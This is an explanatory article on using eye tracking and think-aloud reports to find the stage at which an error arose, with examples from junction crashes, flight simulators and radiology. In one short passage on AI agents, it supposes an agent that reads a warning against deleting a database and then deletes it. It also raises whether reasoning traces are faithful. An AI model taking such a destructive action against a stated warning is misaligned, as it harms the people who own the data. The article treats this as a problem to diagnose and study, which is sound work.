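# Using Think-Aloud Reports and Eye Tracking to Find the Stage at Which an Error Arose

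## Why the same mistake can begin at different stages

Process tracing records what happens between a cue and a response in order to infer the steps that led to the response. Psychologists and safety researchers use it when the outcome alone doesn't show the cause. For example, a driver, pilot or doctor did the wrong thing even though information that should have changed their action (the critical cue) was available. Researchers mainly record where the person looked and what the person said. Some now ask whether the reasoning that AI systems write out can serve as a third kind of record.

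The most common motorcycle crash in the UK happens when a driver waiting at the end of a side road pulls out in front of a motorcycle that has right of way. Robbins, Allen and Chapman (2018), in *Comparing car drivers' and motorcyclists' opinions about junction crashes*, cite a review of 1,790 British cases in which right-of-way crashes made up 38% of the total. In over 65% of those crashes, the driver reported not having seen the motorcycle. They add that some of these drivers may have seen it, accepted a risky gap and preferred not to admit it. Official statistics don't separate drivers who failed to see the motorcycle from those who saw it and pulled out anyway. According to *Reported road casualties Great Britain*, the factor most often recorded for the other vehicle in fatal and serious motorcycle collisions in 2024 was "ineffective observation".

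Suppose the driver is honest. At least four different failures still fit the crash.

The driver may never have looked at the motorcycle. *Car Drivers’ Skills and Attitudes to Motorcycle Safety*, a research review from the Department for Transport, lists several reasons for this. For instance, the windscreen frame can hide a motorcycle, and a driver who takes the junction at speed has little time for checks. Slimmer windscreen pillars or a slower approach would help this driver, but a brighter jacket on the rider makes no difference while a pillar blocks the view.

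The driver may also have looked straight at the motorcycle and failed to notice it, which researchers call a "look but fail to see" error. The review links this partly to the motorcycle's narrow shape and partly to expectation, since drivers who seldom meet motorcycles don't look out for them. A remedy for this error has to change what drivers expect. Psychologists at Nottingham Trent University have tried short explanatory videos. Road Safety GB's *Video tutorial shown to cut driver blind spots toward motorcyclists* (2025) reports that, of 71 car drivers who watched, 92% said they understood the causes of these collisions better and 88% said they were likely to drive differently. The headline claims that the video cut blind spots, but these figures only measure what drivers said about their understanding and intentions.

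A driver can also notice the motorcycle, recognise it, and still misjudge when it will arrive. In the "size-arrival effect", smaller objects seem further away and later to arrive than larger ones. Looking more carefully will not correct this misjudgement, but a habit of leaving a bigger gap for motorcycles might.

The last possibility is that the driver noticed the motorcycle and then forgot it while checking the other direction. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, based on experiments in a driving simulator. This driver looked properly the first time but didn't look again just before moving off.

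### The seven stages

An analyst can divide the handling of a cue into seven stages, any of which can fail.

| Stage | What the person does | How it fails at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at | Rests their gaze on the cue | The windscreen pillar hides the motorcycle |
| Registered | Notices the cue, and could report it at that moment | The driver's gaze lands on the motorcycle, but the driver notices only an empty road |
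| Understood | Grasps what the cue is and what it means | The driver takes the motorcycle for a slow moped |
| Projected forward | Works out what will happen next | The driver expects the motorcycle to arrive later than it will |
| Retained | Keeps the cue in mind until the decision | A look the other way drives the motorcycle out of memory |
| Weighed | Gives the cue its due influence on the decision | The driver knows the gap is too small and, being late, takes it |
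| Acted on | Carries out the decision | The driver decides to wait, but a foot slips off the brake |

Everyday words don't match these stages well, so they need definitions. "Seen" fits worst, because people use it both for looking at something and for noticing it; here, a person has seen a cue only once they have registered it. "Interpreted" covers both understanding the cue and projecting forward. "Discounted" applies to the weighing stage and means that the person registered and understood the cue but gave it too little weight. So the driver who judges the arrival time correctly and goes anyway has discounted a cue, but the driver who misjudges the time has not, even though a bystander could not tell the two errors apart.

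Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. The Department for Transport review divides the driver's task into looking, realising that what they see is a motorcycle, and correctly deciding whether it poses a hazard. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, lists fixation, awareness, understanding, projection and action for airline pilots. Irwin and Kelly identified attention, perception, interpretation, decision making and action after coding 223 pilots' accounts of incidents. None of these lists has a separate stage for memory. The main reason for adding one is the simulator work on junctions.

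Analysts put the stages in a fixed order for convenience. Uhlarik and Comerford (2002), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions*, object that models built from information-processing steps make the process look static and finite. One alternative they describe, the perception/action cycle, has no fixed beginning or end. What a person finds in the world changes their working picture of it, which directs where they look next, and what they find there changes the picture again. In their example, a pilot on a familiar route sees a river, remembers that high ground lies ahead, and searches to the north for the mountain.

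Drivers at junctions loop in the same way. They look right, left, ahead and often right again, and a driver who expects only cars will search for cars. A failure to look can therefore come from an understanding of the road that the driver formed years earlier. When an analyst assigns an error to a stage, the analyst is claiming only that the cue was missed or lost at that stage on that occasion, not explaining why.

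### Endsley's levels and the error counts

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer, who in 1995 defined three levels of situation awareness, loosely a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Level 1 is perceiving the elements in the environment, Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. Uhlarik and Comerford illustrate the levels with a pilot approaching high ground. The pilot reaches Level 1 by seeing the terrain, Level 2 by recognising that it is hazardous, and Level 3 by estimating when the aircraft would hit it, and so when to turn.

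Looking and registering both fall within Level 1, understanding is Level 2 and projecting forward is Level 3. Weighing and acting come after situation awareness and lie outside the levels. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, reproduce the taxonomy of errors that Endsley built on the levels. It classes forgetting as a Level 1 error, along with cases where information was unavailable, hard to detect, unmonitored or misperceived. The driver who noticed the motorcycle and forgot it therefore made an error at the same level as the driver who couldn't see it behind the car's pillar.

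Measuring situation awareness also has a different purpose from finding the failed stage. Endsley treats situation awareness as a product, separate from the activities that produce it, so a measure of it should establish whether the pilot knows about the terrain. Someone trying to find the failed stage mostly needs to learn how the pilot came to know about it.

In 1996, Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy to 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and controllers voluntarily report things that went wrong. According to Schulz and colleagues, 76.3% of the errors were at Level 1, 20.3% at Level 2 and 3.4% at Level 3.

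Incident reports are too weak as evidence to show that pilots' errors mostly begin with a failure to notice something. People write them afterwards, knowing how the event ended, and the reports don't record where anyone looked or what anyone was thinking at the time. Someone who never noticed a warning can't remember missing it and can only infer later that they must have. Someone who noticed the warning and then forgot it could draw the same conclusion just as easily.

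The medical count by Schulz and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the coder. Two experts read 200 reports from a German incident system for anaesthesia and critical care, and found an error of situation awareness in 163. Perception accounted for about 47% of those, comprehension for 39% and projection for 15%, a much more even split than in aviation. The difference has been attributed partly to training and partly to the work, since pilots always have the same instruments in front of them, whereas an anaesthetist has to go and look for information. That may be right, but the two experts, working independently, agreed on the level in only 66.9% of cases, compared with 90% for whether there was an error at all. Their kappa for the level was 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When related errors occurred at several levels, their rule was to code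 the most basic one, which pushes the count towards perception.

In one of the experts' cases, an anaesthetist took over a patient during an operation, hung a fresh infusion bag, and unknowingly flushed concentrated adrenaline out of the line and into the patient. Perhaps nobody had mentioned the adrenaline at the handover, or the anaesthetist had been told and forgot. The experts recorded both possibilities, and it is hard to see what else they could have done with the information in the report.

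Researchers still code such reports because they are cheap and plentiful. Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware* describes a November 2024 US Federal Aviation Administration study of 155 reports on helicopter air ambulances, about two thirds of them from the same voluntary system that Jones and Endsley used. Situational awareness was again the most frequent human factor. Such counts are a reasonable guide to which incidents deserve study, but to place an error at a stage, a researcher needs a record made while the person was still working.

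### What gaze and speech record

An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking, many times a second. Most current devices shine infrared light at the eye and film the pupil together with the light's reflection from the cornea. The person first looks at some known points so that the software can convert the camera image into a direction of gaze. Eyes move across a scene in jumps, and each rest between jumps, usually a fraction of a second long, is called a fixation. Researchers then draw an area of interest around a cue or an instrument and count the fixations inside it. The total time that gaze rests there is the dwell time.

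What counts as a fixation depends on a threshold that researchers choose. In the first of their junction experiments, Robbins and colleagues counted a fixation when gaze stayed within 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, for 100 milliseconds. That was enough to show which side of the junction the driver was looking towards. In the third, with better equipment, they required gaze to stay on the vehicle, within half a degree, for more than 60 milliseconds, so they could tell that a driver had looked at the motorcycle itself. Dwell time is often reported as an average, such as 30% of a flight spent on the main flight display, and Mumaw and Billman point out that an average loses the timing. A pilot with an ordinary percentage may still not have looked in the seconds after a warning appeared.

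Gaze gives the most direct evidence about the first stage, but even there it is not fully reliable. People can notice movement out of the corner of their eye without fixating on it, and they can look at a display while thinking about something else.

Eye tracking is older than the computer. Around 1900 the American psychologist Edmund Huey recorded readers' eye movements with a plaster cup that sat on the eyeball and moved a pointer. In 1901 Raymond Dodge and Thomas Cline instead photographed light reflected from the cornea, and the present technique developed from theirs. By the late 1940s Paul Fitts and colleagues were filming pilots' eyes during instrument landings to find out which dials they used and for how long.

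A think-aloud report is a record of what people say when a researcher asks them to speak their thoughts. People give concurrent reports while doing the task and retrospective reports afterward, sometimes prompted by a replay of their own gaze. These reports can reveal stages that eye tracking doesn't. For example, a doctor might read a blood result and say that the potassium is high but the sample was probably old. That doctor has looked at the value, registered it, understood it and given it little weight, but an eye tracker would have shown only a fixation on a number. It is harder to interpret what people don't mention, since they leave out much of what they notice. Retrospective reports also depend on memory, and having to talk during the task may change how people think, an effect that researchers call reactivity.

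Think-aloud reports grew out of a dispute over introspection, a method in which early psychologists trained observers to describe and analyse their own mental states. In the 1930s, the German psychologist Karl Duncker asked participants in his problem-solving studies only to focus on the problem and say whatever came to mind. Adriaan de Groot used the method with chess masters in the 1940s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later compared such transcripts, line by line, with the steps of computer programs that solved the same problems.

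### Agents and reasoning traces

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a file reader or web browser and choosing each action based on earlier results. Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act.

Agents can make the same kind of mistake as the driver. An agent may open a file that contains a warning against deleting a database, and a few steps later delete the database. Researchers cannot tell from the action alone whether the agent misread the warning, lost track of it or gave it too little weight. The trace seems the obvious place to check because, like a concurrent report, it is written in ordinary language, in the order of the work, and before anyone knows how the task came out. In one respect it is closer to the work than speech is, because the model's later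 output depends partly on the text it has already written. Researchers still have to test whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

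## Choosing the cue and setting the rules before collecting data

Researchers can use gaze recordings and spoken reports to place an error at a stage only if they have decided beforehand what a failure at each stage would look like. Otherwise, a researcher who sees a pilot miss a warning could too easily conclude that a long stare at another dial was the cause. The researcher first chooses the critical cue and the response it calls for, then the period in which a person could use the cue. After checking that people can see the cue and know what it means, the researcher writes the rule for assigning errors to stages and plans comparison trials in which people respond correctly.

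### The cue, the response and the time window

Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues had to make most of these decisions in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*. They put 19 airline first officers in a Boeing 737 simulator as the monitoring pilot, who checks what the flying pilot does. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made scripted mistakes. In one, the captain asked for a flap setting with a limit of 170 knots while the aircraft was still flying at about 190. The critical cue was the airspeed, which the main flight display shows next to the limit, and the correct response was to wait before setting the flaps.

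Even here, Zaal and colleagues had to define the correct response. One first officer warned the captain and held off for a few seconds, but then moved the flap handle slightly early, so the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit. They counted this as a success because the first officer had spotted the problem, but under a rule based on airspeed alone it would have been a miss. In medicine, where experts often disagree about the right response, it makes sense to ask several of them separately and drop any cue on which they differ.

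The time window is harder to get right. For the flap mistake, it opened when the captain made the request and closed when the first officer moved the handle. Pilots who obeyed at once therefore had very short windows, so their gaze figures are hard to compare with those of pilots who waited. The airspeed was on display before the request, so opening the window a fixed number of seconds earlier would have given everyone a more equal chance to look at it.

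Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, suggest a way to check whether people can see a cue using only a pen. In their example, a panda is hidden in a picture of black metal musicians. An observer follows the pen with their eyes as the experimenter moves it away from the panda, and says stop when they can no longer make the panda out. The experimenter then moves the pen inwards from far away, and repeats both steps in several directions. The average stopping points show how far from the panda a person can look and still identify it. This area shrinks when neighbouring objects are close to the target and resemble it. Similarly, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021), in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, drivers can identify a road sign with an unusual shape from the corner of their eye, but easily confuse signs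 that share a shape and differ only in text or picture.

The observer in the pen test already knows about the panda, so the test shows only that someone who expects the cue can see it. A stricter check is to show the scene to other pilots, tell them nothing about the cue, and ask what they notice. The researcher also needs to know whether the participants understand the cue, and can find out with a short knowledge test. The test should come after the session, because pilots asked about flap limits beforehand would know what to watch.

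### Natural and planted cues

The captain's request was a planted cue, which an experimenter inserts to see whether it changes the response. Natural cues, such as the motorcycle at the junction or a tumour on a patient's scan, occur during real work.

Natural cues occur at their normal rate and with real stakes. But the researcher often can't establish exactly when the cue became available, how visible it was, or what the right response would have been at the time. There may also be nobody to compare the participant with, because no one else faced the same cue in the same situation.

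A researcher who plants a cue knows when it appeared and can give it to every participant. Those who respond correctly then supply the comparison trials. However, planting cues makes the task somewhat less realistic. The pilots in the simulator met 15 challenges in about two hours, far more than they would in ordinary flying, and people who keep meeting problems may start to look for them. Zaal and colleagues tried to limit this by telling pilots only that the study concerned how their activities contribute to safety. The captain in their study was also more passive than captains normally are and relied heavily on prompts, which could have made the first officers more watchful than usual.

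Planted cues are better for finding the failed stage, provided that they resemble things that go wrong in real work and don't come too often. Natural cases can then show whether the same failures occur outside the laboratory. Planting a cue only ensures that the cue was there, so researchers still have to work out what the pilot did with it from gaze, speech and actions.

### The rule for assigning errors

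Under a cautious rule, the analyst considers the stages in order and assigns an error to one only with evidence that the person failed there and got through every earlier stage. Without both kinds of evidence, the analyst records the stages that remain possible, such as "registered or retained". This leaves some errors unassigned, but it avoids the bias towards perception in the coding of the anaesthesia reports.

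| Stage that failed | Observation that would support this | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at | No fixation on the cue during the window, in a recording without gaps | The person noticed the cue from the corner of their eye, or the tracker put the fixation in the wrong place |
| Registered | A fixation on the cue, but the person can't report it when asked straight away | The person noticed it and forgot it within seconds, or was really looking at something next to it |
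| Understood | The person reports the cue but gives it the wrong meaning | The person understood it and explained it badly |
| Projected forward | The person explains the cue correctly but predicts the wrong consequence | The person made no prediction until the researcher asked for one |
| Retained | The person reports the cue early on, but can't report it at the moment of decision | The person remembered it but thought it was out of date |
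| Weighed | The person mentions the cue and its consequence just before deciding, then decides against it | The person had a good reason that the researcher didn't foresee |
| Acted on | The person announces the right action but doesn't carry it out | The person changed their mind without saying so |

The inference in the first row is weaker than it looks, because a person can easily notice a large or moving cue without fixating inside its area of interest. That area may be only a degree or two across. The useful field of view, which is the area around the point of fixation from which a person can extract what the task needs, can be much larger. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give its usual diameter in driving research as 30 degrees, and some later studies considered extending it to 70. The inference is much safer for small print, or when gaze never came near the cue.

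The second row has the opposite problem, because a fixation doesn't prove that the person noticed anything. Hooge and colleagues point to visual search experiments in which people fixated on the target, kept searching, and came back to it later. The table therefore asks for a report as well. An immediate question is best. Mumaw and Billman describe one way to ask it in a simulator, where the evaluator briefly hides the display and asks the pilot for the current value. The interruption may remind pilots to check that value, so researchers can't use it freely before the planted cue. They also shouldn't treat silence in a think-aloud report as evidence that a person failed to register something.

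Two people should apply the rule separately so that the researcher can measure their agreement. It also helps to preregister the study, which means publishing the plan, including the rule, before collecting data. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (2025) recommends both preregistering studies and defining the areas of interest in advance.

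The last step is to collect matched trials, in which people responded correctly to the same cue under the same conditions. Without them, a missing fixation can be mistaken for the cause of an error. Suppose that gaze never reached the cue in 30% of the missed trials and 28% of the correct ones. People can then evidently respond without a recorded look, so the missing fixations explain very little.

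In the simulator, pilots who handled the challenges correctly tended to spend a larger share of their time looking at the relevant display. They also shifted their gaze more from one challenge to the next. But some challenges had few unsuccessful pilots, and Zaal and colleagues ran no statistical tests on this comparison, so it only suggests that looking in the wrong place contributed to the errors.

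### Recording choices that change the result

Several technical settings can move an error from one stage to another even though the person did exactly the same thing.

The size of the area of interest has the most obvious effect. If the area is too small, the researcher will count some real looks as failures to look. If it is too large, a glance at a neighbouring instrument will count as a look at the cue, and the error will seem to have begun at a later stage. Hooge and colleagues recommend a margin around the cue at least as wide as the tracker's typical error. They disagree with an earlier recommendation that areas should be at least 3.2 degrees across even with a very accurate tracker. They consider it too pessimistic, partly because people tend to look near the middle of objects. On a screen 60 centimetres away, one degree is about a centimetre. Their most useful advice is to repeat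 the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas to check whether the main finding depends on how the areas were drawn.

Calibration error is the distance between where a person is looking and where the tracker places their gaze. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, report an error of about half a degree for most commercial screen-based trackers. The error can be far larger with eye-tracking glasses. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, describe a study of eye contact in which the glasses were off by 1.73 to 3.37 degrees. At the distance between the two partners, the eyes and mouth were less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers could score only whether a person looked at the other's face.

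Zaal and colleagues faced a similar limit because they didn't calibrate their tracker for each pilot. They could tell when a pilot looked at the main flight display, but not whether the pilot was looking at the airspeed or the altitude on that screen. For the flap mistake, a recorded look at the display therefore doesn't even establish that the pilot looked at the critical cue.

Calibration can also become inaccurate during a session. Glasses can slip, and a change in pupil size can shift the recorded gaze by several degrees while the eye stays still. Researchers can reduce the error from pupil size by keeping the lighting the same during calibration and recording. They can detect either problem by asking participants to look at known points again at the end of the session.

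The minimum fixation length is how long gaze must rest on the cue to count as a look. A high minimum discards brief looks, so more people seem never to have looked. Gaps in the recording make this worse. If a 150-millisecond fixation has a 30-millisecond gap in the middle, it can split into two fixations of 60 milliseconds, and a researcher who requires 100 milliseconds will count neither. Some researchers, most notably in radiology, also set a threshold for total dwell time.

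Experts give different advice on the sampling rate, which is the number of gaze measurements per second. *From zero to lab* (2026), a guide to building psychology laboratories, recommends at least 200 a second for general cognitive studies. Nyström and colleagues consider 30 enough to tell whether someone fixated on an object, since fixations normally last over 100 milliseconds and so produce about three measurements. They reserve rates of 200 and above for questions about how the eye moves, such as its peak speed. Thirty a second is usually enough to find the failed stage, unless the researcher wants to count very short fixations or the window lasts only a fraction of a second. A 60-millisecond fixation would produce only one or two measurements at that rate.

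The choice between a fixed camera and glasses depends on how much the person has to move. A fixed camera gives gaze positions directly on the screen or instrument panel, but it can lose the eyes when the person turns away. Glasses move with the head and produce a different video for each person, so someone often has to code by hand what the person was looking at. Hooge and colleagues cite a study in which one minute of recording took nine minutes to code. In another, coders were more likely to assign a fixation to a person than to an object at the same distance from the gaze point. This bias could hide the error under study if, for example, a nurse's face is next to the monitor that a doctor failed to check.

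All trackers lose some data. Blinks alone can account for up to about 10% of a recording, according to Niehorster and colleagues, although successful recordings often lose much less. These losses can make people who looked at a cue seem never to have looked. Suppose that 100 people miss a cue and that 70 of them fixated on it, once each. A tracker that loses 10% of fixations will fail to record seven of those looks, so 37 people will seem never to have looked, when the true number is 30.

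A researcher who knows the loss rate can correct the total, since 63 divided by 0.9 is 70, but can't tell which seven people were misplaced. Fewer would be misplaced if people looked more than once. With two fixations each and independent losses, the tracker would miss both only 1% of the time. False hits reduce the number of people recorded as never looking. If the tracker wrongly records a fixation for three of the 30 people who never looked, that number falls from 37 to 34. This is closer to the true 30, but ten people are now in the wrong group.

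Readers need to know how good the recordings were. *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 items for authors to consider, including the calibration procedure, the sampling rate, the processing steps and the amount of lost data. For example, a tracker that should deliver 250 measurements a second but delivers only 225 reliable ones has lost 10%. Niehorster and colleagues add that authors should measure accuracy in every recording they analyse rather than copy it from the manufacturer's specifications. In a study of errors, these figures are worth reporting separately for missed and correct trials, because a difference in data quality could look like a difference in behaviour.

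Dunn and colleagues built on an earlier review of how such choices affect the data. That review has since been retracted (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*). Researchers and clinicians developed the checklist itself through discussion and voting, and Niehorster and colleagues still base their advice on it.

### How much a few errors can show

Serious errors are rare even in a simulator, so a study may end with only a dozen or two to assign. If the analyst assigns nine of 16 errors (56%) to the registered stage, that is only weak evidence that most errors of this kind begin there.

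A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the figure. The Wilson interval suits small samples. With p as the observed proportion, n as the number of errors and z as 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For nine out of 16, this gives about 33% to 77%, so the stage could account for anywhere from a third to three quarters of such errors. With 36 out of 64, the same proportion, the interval narrows to about 44% to 68%, which still doesn't establish that the stage accounts for most of them.

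The true uncertainty is larger still, because the formula assumes that the analyst assigned every case correctly and that the errors are independent. If one tired pilot made four of the 16 errors, there are fewer than 16 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers should therefore report the counts along with any percentage, and avoid ranking stages that differ by only a few cases.

### Analysts who know how it ended

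Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. An analyst who knows that the aircraft exceeded its limit, or that the patient had a tumour, will tend to find the cue more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, it can become so obvious that even jurors without medical training can see it. They then find it hard to accept that a competent radiologist missed it.

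When assigning an error to a stage, an analyst may wrongly assume that anyone who looked at the cue registered and understood it. The analyst would then misclassify a failure to notice the cue as a decision to ignore it.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge someone's reasoning, a related effect called outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in a final sentence describing a good or bad outcome for the patient. The same decisions averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or lower meant insufficient performance.

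Telling analysts to ignore the outcome may not stop it from influencing their judgments. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants judged how likely various outcomes had been, sometimes with instructions to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. In a final session two weeks later, all of them received those instructions. Those who had last judged in hindsight still gave the true outcome an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for those who had last judged in foresight.

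*Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) found that people rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome, the reverse of the usual hindsight bias. But they misremembered their own earlier expectations as closer to what had happened. An analyst's memory of how obvious a cue seemed at first is therefore a poor guide, and analysts should write down any judgement about its visibility before they learn the outcome.

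The standard remedy is blind coding, in which the coder doesn't know how each trial ended. A colleague cuts every recording at the end of the time window, removes anything that reveals the result, and mixes missed trials with correct ones in random order. The coder then applies the assignment rule to every recording. The last two stages depend on what the person decided and did, so the coder should judge the earlier stages before seeing the response.

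The evidence that this works is indirect. The experiment with supervisors shows that a single sentence about the outcome can shift a judgement, so removing it should remove the shift. But every version in the experiment included an outcome, and the experiment measured scores for reasoning, not assignments to stages. A direct test would give coders the same recordings with and without the endings and compare the stages they chose.

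Blind coding also leaves one source of bias, because the coder still knows which cue matters. *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* (2012) describes a visual form of hindsight bias, in which people who know what to expect detect it at a different threshold. Planted cues can make this worse, since the same people see the same scenario repeatedly. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* (2024) warns that instructors who repeatedly run a simulation find it increasingly hard to recall how the case looked the first time. People who have never seen the scenario should therefore judge how visible the cue was.

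Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking coders to guess how each trial ended. If the coders guess right much more often than chance, the recordings still reveal the outcome, and the colleague needs to edit them again.

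## Sorting missed findings by gaze in radiology

Radiology makes it easier than most fields to find the stage at which an error arose. A chest X-ray doesn't change while the doctor reads it, so the critical cue is available throughout. Often the cue is a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer, and the correct response is to report it. Misses are also common. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) cites earlier findings that radiologists fail to report up to 30% of small abnormalities on chest films, although they can see these abnormalities when someone points them out later.

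Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody sorted missed nodules by gaze in 1978. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe the 1978 rule in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. If the radiologist never fixated within 2.8 degrees of the missed nodule, the miss is a search error. Otherwise, the analyst measures how long the gaze stayed there. A stay of less than 600 milliseconds makes the miss a recognition error, on the theory that the radiologist failed to pick the nodule out from the background. A longer stay makes it a decision error, on the theory that the radiologist recognised something suspicious and wrongly dismissed it. Wu and Wolfe (2019) say in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that several separate fixations on the nodule can also indicate a decision error.

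By this rule, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So in about 70% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule or very close to it. Wu and Wolfe say that various later studies found similar proportions.

The three types don't correspond one-to-one with the seven stages. A search error is a failure to look, and a recognition error is roughly a failure to register, but a decision error could begin at any of several stages. A radiologist who takes the nodule for a blood vessel has misunderstood it, while one who suspects a nodule but thinks it too doubtful to mention has discounted it. Another might plan to return to the spot and then forget. All three could look at the nodule for a long time, so their gaze wouldn't distinguish their errors, though what they said while reading the image might.

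### How close the gaze has to come

The 2.8 degrees in the rule is an assumption about the radiologist's useful field of view, which depends on attention as well as eyesight. In Wu and Wolfe's example, someone looking at the centre of a clock face can read any of the numbers, but may not be able to tell in a single fixation which one is out of sequence. The field therefore varies with the task, and is much smaller for a radiologist looking for a faint nodule among ribs and blood vessels than for a driver watching the road.

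Researchers disagree about how small the useful visual field is. Carmody and colleagues describe the field in the 1978 study as 3 degrees. Wu and Wolfe cite a later estimate by Kundel and others that a radius of 3.5 degrees was most effective for finding nodules. They also cite an experiment with images shown for 300 milliseconds, in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from fixation. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* (2021), a review, puts the outer limit on chest X-rays at a radius of 5 degrees. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, an experiment on interruptions, gives 5 degrees as the usual *diameter* for still images. That experiment used 2.5 degrees for its CT scans, partly because people take in less per fixation when an image is more complex.

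The radii are easy to confuse with the diameters, but a circle with a 5-degree radius covers four times the area of one with a 5-degree diameter. On a screen 60 centimetres away, the larger circle is more than 10 centimetres across, wide enough to cover several ribs.

The dwell threshold also varies. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a recognition error as a look of less than about half a second. Donovan and Litchfield (2013), in *Looking for cancer*, followed a convention from mammography and set the limit at one second. They counted only fixations inside a rectangle 1.5 times the diameter of the nodule.

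Ten invented missed nodules show how much these choices matter. The table gives the total gaze time within each distance of each nodule.

| Missed nodule | Dwell time within 2.5 degrees (ms) | Dwell time within 5 degrees (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 350 |
| D | 0 | 700 |
| E | 0 | 1,100 |
| F | 250 | 400 |
| G | 400 | 850 |
| H | 700 | 900 |
| I | 800 | 1,300 |
| J | 1,500 | 2,100 |

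Applying each radius with each threshold gives four different splits.

| Radius and dwell threshold | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 degrees, 600 ms | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.5 degrees, 1,000 ms | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 degrees, 600 ms | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 degrees, 1,000 ms | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The eye movements are identical in all four rows, but an analyst who used the third row would conclude that these radiologists mostly make bad decisions, and one who used the second would conclude that they hardly ever do. Widening the radius turns some search errors into errors of another type and lengthens dwell times, because more fixations fall inside the circle. With the 600-millisecond threshold, for example, a wider radius changes nodule G from a recognition error to a decision error, although the radiologist's gaze was near it all along. Tracker error can shift nodules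 between categories in the same way.

Only nodules A, B, F and J keep the same label in every row. An analyst could report those four as assigned and list the possible types for the other six. Because those six labels vary, the 1978 split can't be compared directly with one obtained under a different rule.

### Scrolling through a CT scan

A CT scan is a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through, each showing a thin slice of the body. The radiologist can look at the right place while the wrong slice is showing, so the researcher has to record which slice is on screen as well as where the radiologist looks.

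In *Searching in Three Dimensions*, Drew, Vo and colleagues (2011) had five radiologists search 12 shortened lung scans for artificial nodules, with an average of ten nodules per scan and three minutes for each scan. Of the nodules they missed, the radiologists never fixated 46%, looked briefly at 44% and looked for a long time at only 9%. Drew and colleagues suggest that people who pause on a slice may overestimate how much of it they have searched. They also acknowledge that their artificial nodules may have been easy to identify, which would keep decision errors low. The time limit may have added to the search errors.

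In a larger study by Rubin and colleagues, *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, thirteen radiologists read 40 scans containing 157 synthetic nodules, each 5 millimetres across. The researchers counted any lung tissue within about 3 centimetres of a gaze point as searched. On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in just over three minutes. The searched region contained 86 to 143 of the nodules, depending on the radiologist. Radiologists detected 47% to 82% of the nodules inside it, and 30% to 73% of all the nodules.

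These figures give a rough split of the misses for two of the radiologists. The one with the lowest detection rate inside the searched region found 47 of the 100 nodules there. This radiologist missed the other 53 despite searching near them, and another 57 lay outside the region, so failures to look made up just over half of the misses. The radiologist with the highest rate found 103 of 124, which leaves 21 misses inside the region and 33 outside, or about 60% from failures to look. These splits count every nodule outside the region as a miss, which changes little because almost all detections were inside. Both shares are about double the 30% from the 1978 study, although the different definitions of "searched" could explain part of the gap.

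The study also gives a reason to think that unsearched nodules may still have affected the radiologists. Rubin and colleagues placed the nodules at random, so a random search of a quarter of the lung should have covered about a quarter of them. According to Wu and Wolfe, the searched regions contained 75%. Something must have drawn the radiologists' eyes towards the nodules, and the most likely explanation is peripheral vision. In AuntMinnie's *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns*, Rubin describes a "remarkable variation" in how well radiologists detect nodules with peripheral vision. A single radius will therefore be too large for some radiologists and too small for others. Radiologists may also have half noticed and dismissed some of the nodules they never looked at directly.

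*What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019) reviews several other kinds of scan, for which the mix of error types differs. In a virtual flight through the colon, most errors were recognition errors and almost none were search errors, perhaps because the software moves the viewer past everything. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices, missed tiny calcium deposits were split evenly between search and recognition errors, while missed larger masses were mostly recognition errors.

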